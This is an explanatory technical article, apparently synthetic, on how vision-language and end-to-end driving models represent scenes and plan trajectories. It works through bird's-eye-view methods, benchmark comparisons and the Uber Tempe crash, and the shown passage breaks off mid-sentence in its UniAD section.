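# Multi-modal foundation models for autonomous driving: how they are built and how safe they have been shown to be

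## What a unified driving model is and what it replaces

A multi-modal foundation model for autonomous driving is a large neural network that takes in camera images, often together with lidar (laser range measurements), maps and text, and outputs a trajectory for the car to follow. A trajectory is a list of future positions, or waypoints, at fixed time steps over the next few seconds. The car that the model drives is called the ego vehicle. Researchers build these models to replace modular systems, in which separate components for perception, prediction, planning and control pass results to one another through interfaces that engineers define. Modular systems can be intricate. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) counts around thirty modules in Stanley, the car that won the 2005 driverless race held by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

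### One pedestrian in a modular system

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van stopped at the kerb, into the path of the ego vehicle. Autoware, an open-source driving system with public documentation, is a convenient example of how a modular design responds.

Detection comes first. Modular systems can use machine learning too, and in the default setup that Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes, a neural network processes each lidar frame and lists the objects it finds, each with a position, a shape and a class. It drops every candidate that scores below 0.35. While the van still hides most of the pedestrian, the few laser returns from a head and one shoulder may score too low for the pedestrian to be listed. If the pedestrian is listed, the entry is a box with a label. It doesn't record the direction of the person's gaze or a second pair of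 feet visible under the van, though a camera image might have shown both clearly.

Tracking then matches detections across frames, gives each object an identity and estimates its velocity. Estimating velocity takes more than one frame, so the estimate is weakest when the pedestrian first appears. The tracker publishes ten times a second, and at 40 km/h the car covers 1.1 metres between updates. Prediction extends each track into a future path, by default along the lanes of a stored map. This works better for the van than for somebody stepping off the kerb between crossings. For each object, Autoware's public interface gives the planner a probability that the object exists, a class with a confidence level, and the object's motion, shape and predicted paths.

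Autoware's *Planning* lists, among the planner's other inputs, a cloud of obstacle points and a grid that marks blind spots as unknown. The points can include a pedestrian whom the detector missed, but they carry neither shape nor velocity. The car slows for a blind spot, such as the space behind the van, only if somebody has written a rule for it. Autoware's *Occlusion Spot* documents one such rule, which considers only the spots from which a hidden pedestrian would reach the car's path before the car does. For example, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second from 3 metres to the side would reach the path in two seconds, while a car travelling at 10 metres per second would take three seconds to reach a van 30 metres ahead. The car would therefore slow enough for emergency braking to suffice. The documentation describes the module as a prototype that may brake excessively when perception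 reports things that are not there.

The last stage, control, receives the trajectory as points with a position, speed and acceleration, and turns it into steering and braking. The trajectory does not include the reason for braking, and the controller does not need it.

A badly chosen interface can do serious harm. In March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then switched its label for her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and discarded her tracking history at each change. Without that history, it mostly predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label held for a moment, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. Her predicted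 path did not lie fully across the car's until 1.2 seconds before impact. A separate rule, meant to guard against false alarms, then suppressed braking for one second. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the system while distracted by a phone. It listed Uber's weak assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

### The same pedestrian in one network

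An end-to-end model is a network trained as a whole, from sensor input to planned path. Some, such as UniAD (2023), also produce intermediate outputs that people can inspect. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, apply the term only to systems that take raw sensor input, whereas Tampuu and colleagues apply it to any system in which a neural network makes the main driving decisions. Autoware's optional learned planner, which takes tracked objects as input instead of pixels, would qualify only under the second definition. The narrower definition is the useful one here because the argument is about what happens between the sensors and the plan.

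In the simplest version, a neural network takes in camera frames, converts them through successive layers into arrays of numbers with no assigned meaning, and turns those into waypoints. No hand-set threshold deletes the half-hidden pedestrian. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a car that is out of sight at night but whose headlights reflect off other objects. A network can learn to use the reflection, which a list of object positions would leave out. Feet visible under a van are a similar cue. But the network will use such cues only if its training encouraged it to. The waypoints alone also do not show whether the car slowed for the pedestrian, for the van, or because human drivers tend to slow on similar streets.

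The newer designs start from a foundation model, a large network that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. A vision-language model (VLM) is a foundation model that reads images and text and writes text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) extends it to put out driving actions or paths. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, write the whole thing as

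$$a_t = H(F(x)),$$

where $x$ is the input (images, perhaps lidar, the instruction, the car's own speed), $F$ is the VLM, and $H$ is the action head, the part that converts the VLM's internal state into an action $a_t$ at time $t$. The head may write waypoints as text, calculate them directly as numbers, choose among candidate paths, or refine a path step by step out of random noise.

Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* describes the inputs to EMMA, a research model from the robotaxi company Waymo, as camera images, a route command such as "go straight" and a text record of the car's recent motion. EMMA outputs a series of future waypoints, which should be closer together if the car is to brake. The hope is that pretraining supplies knowledge that driving data lack. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, by Jiang, Huang and colleagues, gives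 the example of associating a siren with giving way. Knowing that people emerge from behind parked vans is presumably the same sort of knowledge. Some vision-language-action models also write out their reasoning before the path, though the survey notes that explanations from language models of this kind carry no formal safety guarantee.

Hu and colleagues sort the field into vision-action models, which go from images to actions without language, and two kinds of VLA. In a single-system VLA, one model does everything. In a dual-system VLA, a slow VLM passes guidance to a faster planner, so the VLM might flag the van as a hazard early on while the planner handles the braking. This split brings back an interface, so designers again have to decide what information to pass across it.

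### How the models learn and how people test them

Developers train these models in two main ways. Imitation learning adjusts the network until its output matches recorded human or expert driving. Reinforcement learning (RL) lets the model make its own attempts, scores them (progress raises the score, a collision lowers it), and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A weakness of imitating careful drivers is that they seldom get into trouble, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from it.

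Testing divides in a similar way, into open-loop and closed-loop tests. An open-loop test compares the model's planned path with a recording of a human driver. If the model brakes half a second late for the pedestrian, the recording still shows the human braking in time, and the error appears as a small distance between the two paths. In a closed-loop test, the model drives the car, in simulation or on a road. If it brakes late, the car gets closer to the pedestrian, the next image shows this, and the model has to correct for it to avoid a collision.

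### The case for unifying, and the case against

People who favour one network make two arguments. The first is that errors in a modular system accumulate. Each component takes its predecessor's output as given, so a wrong label in perception leads to a wrong predicted path and then a wrong plan. The second is that the components are trained for intermediate goals rather than for driving itself. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016), the NVIDIA paper that revived the approach, argued that people choose goals such as lane detection because they are easy to interpret, which does not guarantee the best driving. A detector trained to find all objects equally well uses capacity on distant parked cars that it could have used on the nearby pedestrian. Tampuu and colleagues add the example of a rolling ball. On a residential street the car should brake,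 because a child may follow, but on a motorway braking hard may be worse than hitting the ball. In a modular system, perception engineers must first decide that balls are worth detecting, others must then weight them differently in different places, and this must be repeated for a very long list of rare situations.

Companies make the same point in more practical terms. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, conceded that modular code had been much easier to debug but said that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. The British company Wayve argues that its single network adapts more easily to new cities.

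The first argument is often stated too strongly. A unified network can also miss the pedestrian, and everything it computes from that miss will be wrong. The advantage of joint training is that when the final path is bad, the training signal reaches the early layers that failed to detect the pedestrian. Modern modular systems also lose somewhat less information than critics suggest. Tampuu and colleagues object that a detection's uncertainty is often lost between modules, but Autoware's interface passes on at least an existence probability and a class confidence.

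Opponents reply that faults can't be located in a system without separate parts. Waymo (2026) warns that pure end-to-end designs risk "black box failures", and it uses a separate onboard component to check every trajectory its driving system proposes. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs the company's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models "still hallucinate". Waymo, like Tesla and Wayve, has a product to defend, but researchers with no fleet report the same difficulty. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) lists interpretability and verifiability among the significant challenges for end-to-end planning. End-to-end models are harder to verify because their functions are hard to test separately. In a modular system, an engineer can measure how often a pedestrian detector misses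 people at 30 metres without involving the planner, but Bojarski and colleagues acknowledged that NVIDIA's network has no clean break between the part that extracts features and the part that steers.

The Tempe crash offers evidence for both unified and modular designs. The fault in the tracking history occurred at an interface, where advocates of unified models would expect it. But the car had logged a label and a predicted path at each step, so investigators could reconstruct the fault to a tenth of a second. Uber could then change the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed. A network without intermediate outputs would have left only sensor data and a planned path, and fixing it would have meant training it further and retesting everything.

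Many current designs therefore fall in between, including the one described in Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), which combines learned features with explicit objects and road elements. There is little evidence for any general rule for choosing a design. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) proposes a checklist of twelve yes-or-no criteria and reports that it fully or partly matched the actual design of seven out of ten systems, but that sample is too small to rely on.

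### From ALVINN to the driving VLAs

Unified driving models are older than most of the modular systems they now compete with. In 1989, *ALVINN*, by Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University, described a network with 29 hidden units that took a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a coarse laser range image and chose among 45 steering directions. After half an hour of training on 1,200 simulated road images, it drove a van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. A hand-built system with a faster computer drove the same course twice as fast, but had taken many months to tune. NVIDIA's DAVE-2 took the same approach in 2016 with a much larger network and about 72 hours of human driving. On a typical drive in New Jersey, it steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. If each human takeover lasted six seconds, as the team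 assumed in its simulator, that is one takeover every five minutes. The network only steered, so the 98% figure doesn't measure whether a car would brake for a pedestrian.

In 2022 and 2023, UniAD and VAD each combined perception, prediction and planning in a single model. Driving models that used language appeared at about the same time. Jiang and colleagues classify early ones, such as DriveGPT-4 (2023), as explainers, which generated descriptions of the scene while a conventional controller drove. From 2024 on, models such as EMMA produced the path themselves, and later ones added longer chains of reasoning before acting.

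### What a builder or assessor has to settle

Anyone who builds or judges such a model faces several decisions, and the van is a fair test of each. The representation of the scene must keep enough detail about a half-hidden person for the model to act on. Perception, prediction and planning can share one network in several ways, and the builder has to choose which intermediate outputs to keep. If the model reasons in writing about the van, someone must check whether that reasoning changes the braking. It also matters whether recorded driving can teach the right response or the model needs trial and error, and whether what it learned in simulation still works with real sensors. Evaluators need to know how closely matching a recorded path relates to driving well, and how the model compares with modular planners when its actions affect what happens next. Crash records from public roads are the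 most direct evidence of harm, provided it is known which system was driving and over how many miles. Before release, someone must decide what should stop the car when the model's plan is wrong, and how much proof is enough.

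## Choosing how the model represents the scene

A camera captures a pedestrian behind a van as a small patch of pixels, but the car needs the person's position in metres to brake in time. Builders disagree about where in the model this conversion should happen. Some keep the scene as image tokens in each camera's perspective and rely on the network to infer distances as it plans. Others first convert the scene to a bird's-eye view (BEV), a top-down grid at fixed scale centred on the ego vehicle. Some recent models use both.

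### Image tokens and top-down grids

A VLM takes in image tokens by default. Its vision encoder divides each image into patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that the language part processes alongside the tokens for words. Because VLMs learn from enormous collections of captioned images, their tokens carry a lot of information about what things are. They carry less about where things are. Six cameras produce six separate sets of tokens, and nothing in the format links a cyclist leaving the left edge of the front image to the same cyclist entering the right edge of the front-left image. The number of tokens also grows with every camera and every past frame, as *BEVLM* (Monninger, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out.

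VLMs are particularly weak at estimating distances. For *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team, working with Huazhong University of Science and Technology, tested thirteen VLMs on this task in driving scenes. The best, the team's own driving model, had a root-mean-square error of 7.78 metres, nearly two car lengths, compared with 13.17 metres for the general-purpose model it was built from. The team attributes the improvement to cues such as the regular spacing of parked cars, and says it does not come from precise geometry inside the model.

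Each cell in a BEV grid covers a fixed area of ground, and the planned trajectory uses the same coordinates. *BEV-VLM* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds that a slight change in the car's heading can require a quite different path but barely alters a camera image. In a grid aligned with the car, the same change visibly rotates the whole road.

The drawback is that a camera image shows an object's direction but not its distance. *Less is More* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) rejects BEV because the conversion from camera images loses information, introduces errors that carry over into planning, and requires top-down training labels that are expensive and scarce. Its planner, Max-V1, works from a single front-camera image. How serious the objection is depends on how the conversion works.

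### Lift, splat, shoot

Philion and Fidler (2020), in *Lift, Splat, Shoot*, introduced a method that many later models have adapted. Its name lists its three steps.

"Lift" gives each pixel a set of possible depths. For every pixel, a network outputs a context vector $\mathbf{c}$, which describes what the pixel shows, and a probability $\alpha_d$ for each of a fixed set of distances $d$. In the published experiments, the distances ran from 4 to 45 metres in steps of one metre. The method then places a copy of the context vector at every distance along the pixel's line of sight, scaled by the probability of that distance:

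$$\mathbf{c}_d = \alpha_d\,\mathbf{c}.$$

Take a pixel on the pedestrian's shoulder, and suppose that there are only three distances, 10, 20 and 30 metres, with probabilities 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Real context vectors are longer, but let this one be $(2, -1, 4)$. Then

$$\mathbf{c}_{10} = (0.2, -0.1, 0.4), \quad \mathbf{c}_{20} = (1.4, -0.7, 2.8), \quad \mathbf{c}_{30} = (0.4, -0.2, 0.8).$$

The three copies add up to the original vector. The network places most of the pedestrian's vector at 20 metres and the rest at the other two distances, because its distance estimate could be wrong.

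"Splat" flattens these points onto the ground. The method uses each camera's known position, direction and optics to calculate where every point lies relative to the car. It treats each grid cell as a pillar of unlimited height and adds up everything inside. Philion and Fidler used half-metre cells reaching 50 metres in each direction, giving a 200-by-200 grid. If the shoulder pixel points straight ahead from the centre of the grid, its copies land 20, 40 and 60 cells in front. If a pixel from a neighbouring camera also contributes $(0.6, 0, 1.2)$ to the cell at 20 metres, that cell then holds $(2.0, -0.7, 4.0)$. The sum combines evidence from both cameras without any rule for matching their images. A second network then processes the grid much as it would an image.

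If the pedestrian is really 10 metres away, the correct cell has received a tenth of the evidence, and the strongest signal is 10 metres too far away. The method uses no depth sensor, even in training. It learns depth indirectly, because a wrong depth puts features in the wrong cells and makes the final top-down prediction worse. Where depth stays ambiguous, features smear into streaks along the line of sight, which Chen and colleagues cite as a reason to add lidar.

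"Shoot" chooses a path. The second network assigns a cost to each cell, and the planner compares a fixed set of 1,000 template trajectories, obtained by clustering recorded human driving. The probability of template $\tau_i$, given the sensor observations $o$, falls as the costs $C_o$ of the cells along it add up:

$$p(\tau_i \mid o) = \frac{\exp\left(-\sum_{(x,y)\in\tau_i} C_o(x,y)\right)}{\sum_{j}\exp\left(-\sum_{(x,y)\in\tau_j} C_o(x,y)\right)}.$$

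A template with a total cost of 2 is therefore about 20 times as probable as one with a total cost of 5. The car follows the most probable template. An engineer can later use the cost map to find which cells made a template less probable, but the map doesn't show why those cells have a high cost.

### Queries and fusion

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *BEVFormer*, go in the opposite direction, from the grid back to the images. Their model starts with a learned vector, called a query, for each cell. For the cell 20 metres ahead, it sets up a column of points at several preset heights above the ground, calculates where each point would appear in each camera, and samples the image features around those places. For the query $Q_p$ of cell $p$, the result is

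$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}_{\text{hit}}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{V}_{\text{hit}}}\sum_{j=1}^{N_{\text{ref}}} \text{DeformAttn}\left(Q_p,\ \mathcal{P}(p,i,j),\ F_t^i\right),$$

where $\mathcal{V}_{\text{hit}}$ is the set of cameras in which the column appears, $F_t^i$ holds the features of camera $i$ at time $t$, $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of points in the column, and $\mathcal{P}(p,i,j)$ is the pixel where its $j$-th point falls. DeformAttn (deformable attention) samples a few places near that pixel and takes a weighted sum, with weights that the network has learned to predict.

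This approach avoids an explicit depth estimate, which Li and colleagues think earlier grids are too sensitive to. The ambiguity remains, though, because points above several cells can project onto the same shoulder pixel, and the learned weights must determine which cell the pedestrian is placed in.

BEVFormer also keeps the previous grid, shifts it to account for the car's own movement, and combines it with the new one. According to Li and colleagues, this improves estimates of speed and helps the model find objects that are largely hidden. If the pedestrian was in view before walking behind the van, the grid may still contain information about them. BEVFormer scored 56.9% on the standard detection score for nuScenes, a public dataset of a thousand 20-second drives recorded with six cameras and lidar. The best earlier method scored 47.9%.

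Lidar makes the conversion simpler because every laser return includes its distance. *BEVFusion* (2022) describes a network that merges camera and lidar features in one shared grid, then passes the result to separate output heads for different tasks. The network set a new best result on nuScenes with 1.9 times less computation, although many researchers had believed that fusion worked best at the level of individual lidar points.

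### Looking for geometry inside a VLM

If VLM features already contained the 3D layout of the scene, builders could skip the grid. The Qwen team tested this by keeping a VLM's weights fixed and attaching a BEV head, a small network that builds a top-down grid. The head combines the two methods above by using Lift-Splat depth estimates as the starting values for BEVFormer-style queries. Because the head can only extract what the features contain, its accuracy gives an idea of how much usable geometry they hold.

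The main measure was mean average precision (mAP). A detector outputs boxes, each with a confidence score. In the nuScenes version, a box is correct if its centre lies within a set distance of a real object's centre, measured on the ground. Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found. If there are ten pedestrians and the detector outputs eight boxes, six of them correct, precision is 75% and recall is 60%. Accepting less confident boxes usually raises recall and lowers precision, and average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve. mAP averages the result over object classes and four distance limits (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres). A box centred 1.5 metres from a pedestrian's centre therefore counts as correct at two of the four limits, although 1.5 metres can be the difference between standing on the kerb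 and standing in the lane. mAP also gives a car parked behind the ego vehicle the same weight as one in its path.

The table shows results on nuScenes. The scores for road layout and occupancy are mIoU, the overlap between prediction and truth as a percentage of the area or volume that either covers, averaged over classes. OpenScene is a second, larger set of recordings.

| Model | Training data | Detection (mAP) | Road layout (mIoU) | Occupancy (mIoU) |
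|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormerV2, extended to all three tasks | nuScenes | 41.94 | 47.76 | 25.72 |
| BEV head on fixed VLM | nuScenes | 35.60 | 55.55 | 20.21 |
| BEV head on fixed VLM | nuScenes and OpenScene | 33.49 | 51.15 | 14.83 |
| Head and VLM trained together | nuScenes and OpenScene | 43.95 | 60.99 | 19.82 |

On detection, the head on the fixed VLM scores 6.34 points lower than the dedicated detector. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* interprets this as evidence that pretraining on images and text doesn't directly expose the structure that driving needs. That seems right for the positions of objects, but the same head beats the detector by almost 8 points on road layout, so the features do contain substantial information about the scene. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the detector's vision encoder started from the same pretrained weights but apparently kept training while the VLM's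 stayed fixed.

Joint training then added 10.46 points over the third row, where the head had trained on both datasets, or 8.35 over the second row. The full model finishes about two points ahead of the detector. The head had already stopped improving when trained alone, so the gain must come from changes inside the VLM, which had to learn most of the geometry from driving labels.

The unified model still scores lower than the detector on occupancy (19.82 against 25.72), the task of dividing the surrounding space into small cubes and labelling what fills each one. The Qwen team blames OpenScene's machine-made labels, which include cubes floating above the road. Adding that dataset cut the fixed-VLM score by more than a quarter. But the head trained only on the cleaner nuScenes labels also trailed, by 5.5 points, so the labels may not fully explain the gap. Occupancy describes height and irregular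 shapes, such as a load sticking out of a lorry, that a flat grid handles badly.

The head also transferred poorly to another dataset. After training on nuScenes, it achieved a combined detection score of 34.13 on nuScenes but only 16.50 on OpenScene, whose cars have eight cameras instead of six. Training on both datasets raised the OpenScene score to 41.86.

Qwen-Drive-1.0 uses the grid as a training signal and lets engineers inspect it, while the planner reads the VLM's internal state. *VGGDrive* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the two forms without building a grid. A separate network, pretrained to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from several images, supplies geometric features, and every layer of the language model uses them to update the image tokens. This raised mAP from 6.15 to 37.49 on a set of questions that includes locating risky objects across cameras. Simply adding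 the same features to the tokens raised it to 30.12.

### Planning from the top-down view alone

BEV-only designs give the language model no camera images. BEV-VLM, by Chen and colleagues, first uses a pretrained BEVFusion network to merge camera and lidar data into a grid covering 50 metres in each direction. Each cell holds a long list of numbers, but a VLM takes an image with red, green and blue channels. Principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising many correlated numbers with a few, therefore reduces each list to three. These become the colours of a picture of the scene from above, which keeps 60–70% of the variance in the original features. The software places the ego vehicle at the centre, facing right, and draws the lanes and road edges from an HD map (a stored map accurate to centimetres) on top. Qwen2.5-VL, a VLM with 7 billion parameters, receives this picture and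 a short instruction, and outputs six waypoints covering the next three seconds.

On nuScenes, BEV-VLM's waypoints were on average 0.15 metres from where the human driver went, compared with 0.32 metres for Waymo's EMMA, the best competitor in the comparison. BEV-VLM's planned paths had no collisions. Without the map drawing, its average error was 0.27 metres.

These results are remarkable but should be read with caution, because all the competitors used only cameras, while BEV-VLM had lidar and a map. The closest comparison is with Max-V1, from the same research group. With the same 7-billion-parameter VLM and one front camera, Max-V1 had an error of 0.33 metres, so the top-down view with lidar but no map was better by 0.06 metres. But Yang and colleagues also report an error of 0.21 metres for Max-V1 with a different VLM, which is lower than BEV-VLM's error without the map. The BEV-VLM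 comparison leaves that version out to keep the base model constant.

The test is also open-loop, meaning that BEV-VLM planned paths for recorded scenes but never drove them. A path that stays within 0.15 metres of a human's safe path will seldom hit anything in the recording, so the zero collision rate adds little information beyond the distance error.

The strangest feature of BEV-VLM's results is that, with the map, its error barely grows over time, from 0.13 metres at one second to 0.16 at three. Error normally grows because a driver's next few seconds are uncertain. EMMA's rises from 0.14 to 0.54 metres over the same period, and BEV-VLM's without the map rises from 0.10 to 0.45. Even on a stricter measure, which takes the error at three seconds instead of averaging up to that point, BEV-VLM's error with the map is only 0.18 metres.

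Chen and colleagues suggest that the map lets the model correct deviations using the geometry of the road. This could explain accuracy from side to side, but not accuracy along the road. That depends on speed, and a map doesn't show how hard the driver is about to press the accelerator. To be only 0.18 metres out after three seconds, the model has to predict the car's average speed to within about 0.06 metres per second, or 0.2 km/h.

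The drawing may therefore leak information about the correct answer. If the map elements were chosen based on the route the car later took, the picture would contain part of the answer. If training and test drives shared streets, a precise map could identify the place, and so reveal how cars in the recordings usually behaved there. Neither is established, and the published description of the drawing is too brief to decide. Simple checks would include drawing the map of the wrong street, testing in a city absent from the training data, or reporting error along the road separately from error across it. Until someone runs such checks, the 0.27 metres without the map is the safer figure for what BEV features contribute.

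*Bird's-Eye-View Informed Reasoning Driver* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes BIRDriver, which also shows a VLM a picture from above, but one drawn entirely by software. The system runs in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded drives, and takes exact object positions from it, which a real car would not have. Vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians appear as coloured boxes, with green trails showing their last two seconds of movement. The stop line takes the colour of the traffic light.

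The VLM writes at most three key points, each with a position and a heading, and a conventional learned planner called PLUTO turns them into a full trajectory. To make the training examples, an algorithm draws a straight line from the start to the end of a real trajectory, keeps the point farthest from the line if the distance exceeds a tolerance, and repeats this on the parts before and after that point.

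The key points are wrong by an average of 3.76 metres lengthwise and 1.08 metres sideways, but they still help in unusual situations. On InterPlan, a set of rare scenarios such as passing a broken-down car by using the oncoming lane, BIRDriver scored 55.29 out of 100, compared with 48.92 for PLUTO alone and 43.51 for the rule-based planner PDM-Closed. This test was closed-loop, so it is stronger evidence about driving than BEV-VLM's. On randomly chosen scenarios with reacting traffic, BIRDriver had no advantage over PDM-Closed (91.26 against 91.64). Because the picture came from perfect data, the experiment can't show how the VLM would perform if the perception system missed a pedestrian.

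### Adding meaning to the grid

A learned grid could hold more information than a drawing, if a language model can use it. *BeLLA* (Mohan, Singh and Kale, 2025) compressed BEVFormer's entire grid into a single token and trained a language model to answer questions from it. BeLLA correctly answered 69.9% of questions about the state of objects, such as whether a car is moving, which was 9.3 points better than the best earlier system, which also used lidar. It did worse than the earlier systems at comparing objects, and its overall accuracy of 59.6% was slightly below the best.

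Monninger and colleagues kept 2,500 BEV tokens, one for each cell of a coarser grid, and compared them with image tokens. On questions about objects in different camera views, BEV tokens raised accuracy from 42.02% to 61.34%. The paper's headline figure of 46.0% is the relative gain, which equals 19.3 percentage points. The image tokens in this comparison came from the same driving network, before it fused its image features into a grid. Tokens from the VLM's own vision encoder, after fine-tuning, reached 62.19%, slightly higher than the BEV tokens.

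BEV tokens therefore performed about as well as good image tokens. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 119 questions, which would make the difference a single answer. The grid's advantage here was that it needed an encoder only about a tenth of the size and roughly half as many tokens.

The same team then used a language model to improve the grid itself. A BEV encoder learns mostly from boxes and road outlines, which carry little information about whether a situation is dangerous. In BEVLM, a language model with fixed weights receives the encoder's grid and answers questions such as what the car can safely do next. When an answer is wrong, the correction passes back through the language model and changes the encoder. The encoder also continues to train on object detection so that the grid keeps its geometry. This is a form of distillation, the transfer of knowledge from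 one network to another, and the finished driving model needs no language model.

The team tested the improved encoder in the driving models UniAD and VAD using NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulation of near-crashes scored from 0 to 5, where 5 means no collision. UniAD's score rose from 2.38 to 3.05, and its collision rate fell from 56% to 47%. VAD's score rose from 3.24 to 3.42. When the team replaced the pretrained language model with a network of the same design and random weights, UniAD's score fell to 1.75, so the gain depended on what the language model had learned in pretraining.

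Results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of around 1 to 1.5. If the 50 runs were independent, UniAD's gain is about 2.4 times its standard error, which is fairly convincing, but VAD's is less than one standard error and could be chance. The improved UniAD is still far from safe, because it crashes in nearly half of the scenarios.

### What a top-down view can lose

Signal colour is the best-documented loss. Mohan and colleagues report that BeLLA underperformed on questions about traffic-light colour and vehicle appearance, and that it struggled at night when the BEV encoder failed to pick up an object. Perception questions had the lowest scores of the four question types in one of their tests. Colour can survive the conversion, however. In one BEV-VLM scene, the compressed picture still contained a trace of a red light and the model planned a stop, but a single scene doesn't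 show how often this happens. BIRDriver avoids the problem by painting the signal onto the stop line, which relies on another component to read the light correctly.

Gestures are harder to represent. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai gives the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand at a crash site and presents VLMs as the way to interpret the gestures. BIRDriver's drawing would show the officer as a brown box, like any other pedestrian. A learned grid might keep some trace of a raised arm, but a whole person fills only about one half-metre cell, and training for detection does little to make the encoder preserve what the arm is doing.

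The original Lift-Splat method discards height by design, since it adds up all the features in each vertical pillar. The features of a road sign over the lane and a car underneath it therefore end up in the same cell, though the network can learn to tell some of these mixtures apart. BEVFormer samples several heights but also stores one vector per cell. The Qwen team thought height important enough to keep a separate three-dimensional version of the features for occupancy.

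Unanticipated objects are a problem mainly for drawn maps, which can show only objects that have a symbol. BIRDriver's map has symbols for construction signs, roadblocks and traffic cones, but not for mattresses. If a mattress lay on the road, the VLM would receive a picture of an empty lane, even if it had learned about mattresses in pretraining. Learned grids are less rigid because features from an unfamiliar object are still stored in some cell, though whether those features affect the plan depends on training.

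For the pedestrian behind the van, the grid is good for combining camera views, storing the pedestrian's position and retaining it just after they go out of sight. The image tokens are more likely to preserve details such as the direction of a glance or the feet visible under the van. This is a strong reason to keep both, although doing so takes more computation.

### The disputes over lidar and HD maps

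Waymo argues that cameras aren't enough for driverless service at scale. It says lidar supplies precise geometry, cameras supply colours and text, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. The company bases this on more than 200 million driverless miles, but its cars drove them with all three sensors, so the miles aren't evidence of how the same cars would have done without lidar.

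Independent researchers support part of the argument. *Progressive Bird's-Eye-View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), lists changes in light, hidden objects and depth errors as weaknesses of camera-only grids, and sparse data and bad weather as weaknesses of lidar-only grids. These weaknesses only partly overlap, so each sensor can compensate for some of the other's failures.

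One argument for using only cameras is that they cost less. Li and colleagues add that cameras can detect distant objects and recognise traffic lights and stop lines, which matter a great deal in cities. Some evidence also suggests that better models can make up for missing sensors. The NAVSIM benchmark scores planned paths on recorded drives for safety, progress and comfort. On it, Wang and colleagues report 88.76 out of 100 for the camera-only VGGDrive and 88.30 for the best planner in their comparison that used both cameras and lidar. When Yang and colleagues added lidar to Max-V1's front camera, they found a trade-off that favoured short-term accuracy.

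The NAVSIM result undermines any claim that lidar is necessary for a high benchmark score, but it is much weaker evidence about safety. The gap is under half a point, and VGGDrive has a 7-billion-parameter VLM that the lidar planners lack. An average over many drives also hides the cases that matter most here, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road. A more useful experiment would be to run one model with and without lidar and report the results separately for darkness, glare and fog.

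Developers are similarly divided over HD maps. Waymo uses its maps as an additional input that helps in poor visibility and on complicated roads, and lets the onboard computer focus on what has changed. The company also uses them to speed up validation before it opens a service. But someone has to survey every street and keep the maps current, and a model that relies on its map may make mistakes when the road no longer matches it. Wayve appeals to these concerns when it claims that its network adapts easily to new cities. Waymo says that it updates its maps continuously and that its cars check for unexpected changes such as a temporary stop sign.

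A model can also draw its own map as it drives, but current versions are limited. Qwen-Drive-1.0's road-layout output reaches 30 metres ahead, which a car at 50 km/h covers in just over two seconds, and overlaps the true layout by 61% on nuScenes. A stored map can also show road that the car's sensors can't see, such as around a bend or behind a parked van. BEV-VLM's results are too puzzling to be strong evidence for stored maps, although the map drawing almost halved its error. Its maps also matched the road. Outdated maps are a harder case, so a fair trial would compare a recently outdated map with a correct map and no map at all.

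## Joining perception, prediction and planning in one network

A driving system has to turn its description of the scene, whether a grid or a set of image tokens, into a path for the car. In 2023, UniAD kept the modular system's sequence of components but had them pass learned vectors to each other instead of object lists, so that they could all be trained together. Most VLAs have since dropped this sequence and get the path from the language model, as text, as special tokens or through a second network attached to it.

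### UniAD's chain of queries

In *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) argued that perception and prediction should be designed to support planning rather than to meet separate goals. Their network, UniAD, uses BEVFormer's encoder to build a top-down grid. Four modules then extract information from the grid as queries, vectors that each represent one object, one road element or the ego vehicle.

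When the pedestrian steps out from behind the van, a detection query in the tracking module registers the pedestrian as a new object. From the next frame on, a track query carries the pedestrian's vector forward and updates it from each new grid, so UniAD needs no separate step to match detections across frames. The mapping module produces similar queries for lanes, dividers and crossings.

The motion module receives both sets. It updates the pedestrian's vector using the other road users, the map elements and the part of the grid around the pedestrian's likely destination, and outputs several possible paths. It does this for all road users at once. The ego vehicle has its own query in the same calculation, so the approaching car can affect the pedestrian's predicted paths. The occupancy module combines the grid with the road users' vectors to predict which cells each of them will occupy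 over the next few moments.

The planner adds a learned vector for the navigation command (left, right or straight on) to the ego query, reads the grid once more and outputs a path $\hat\tau$. When the model runs, a last step moves this path away from predicted obstacles by minimising

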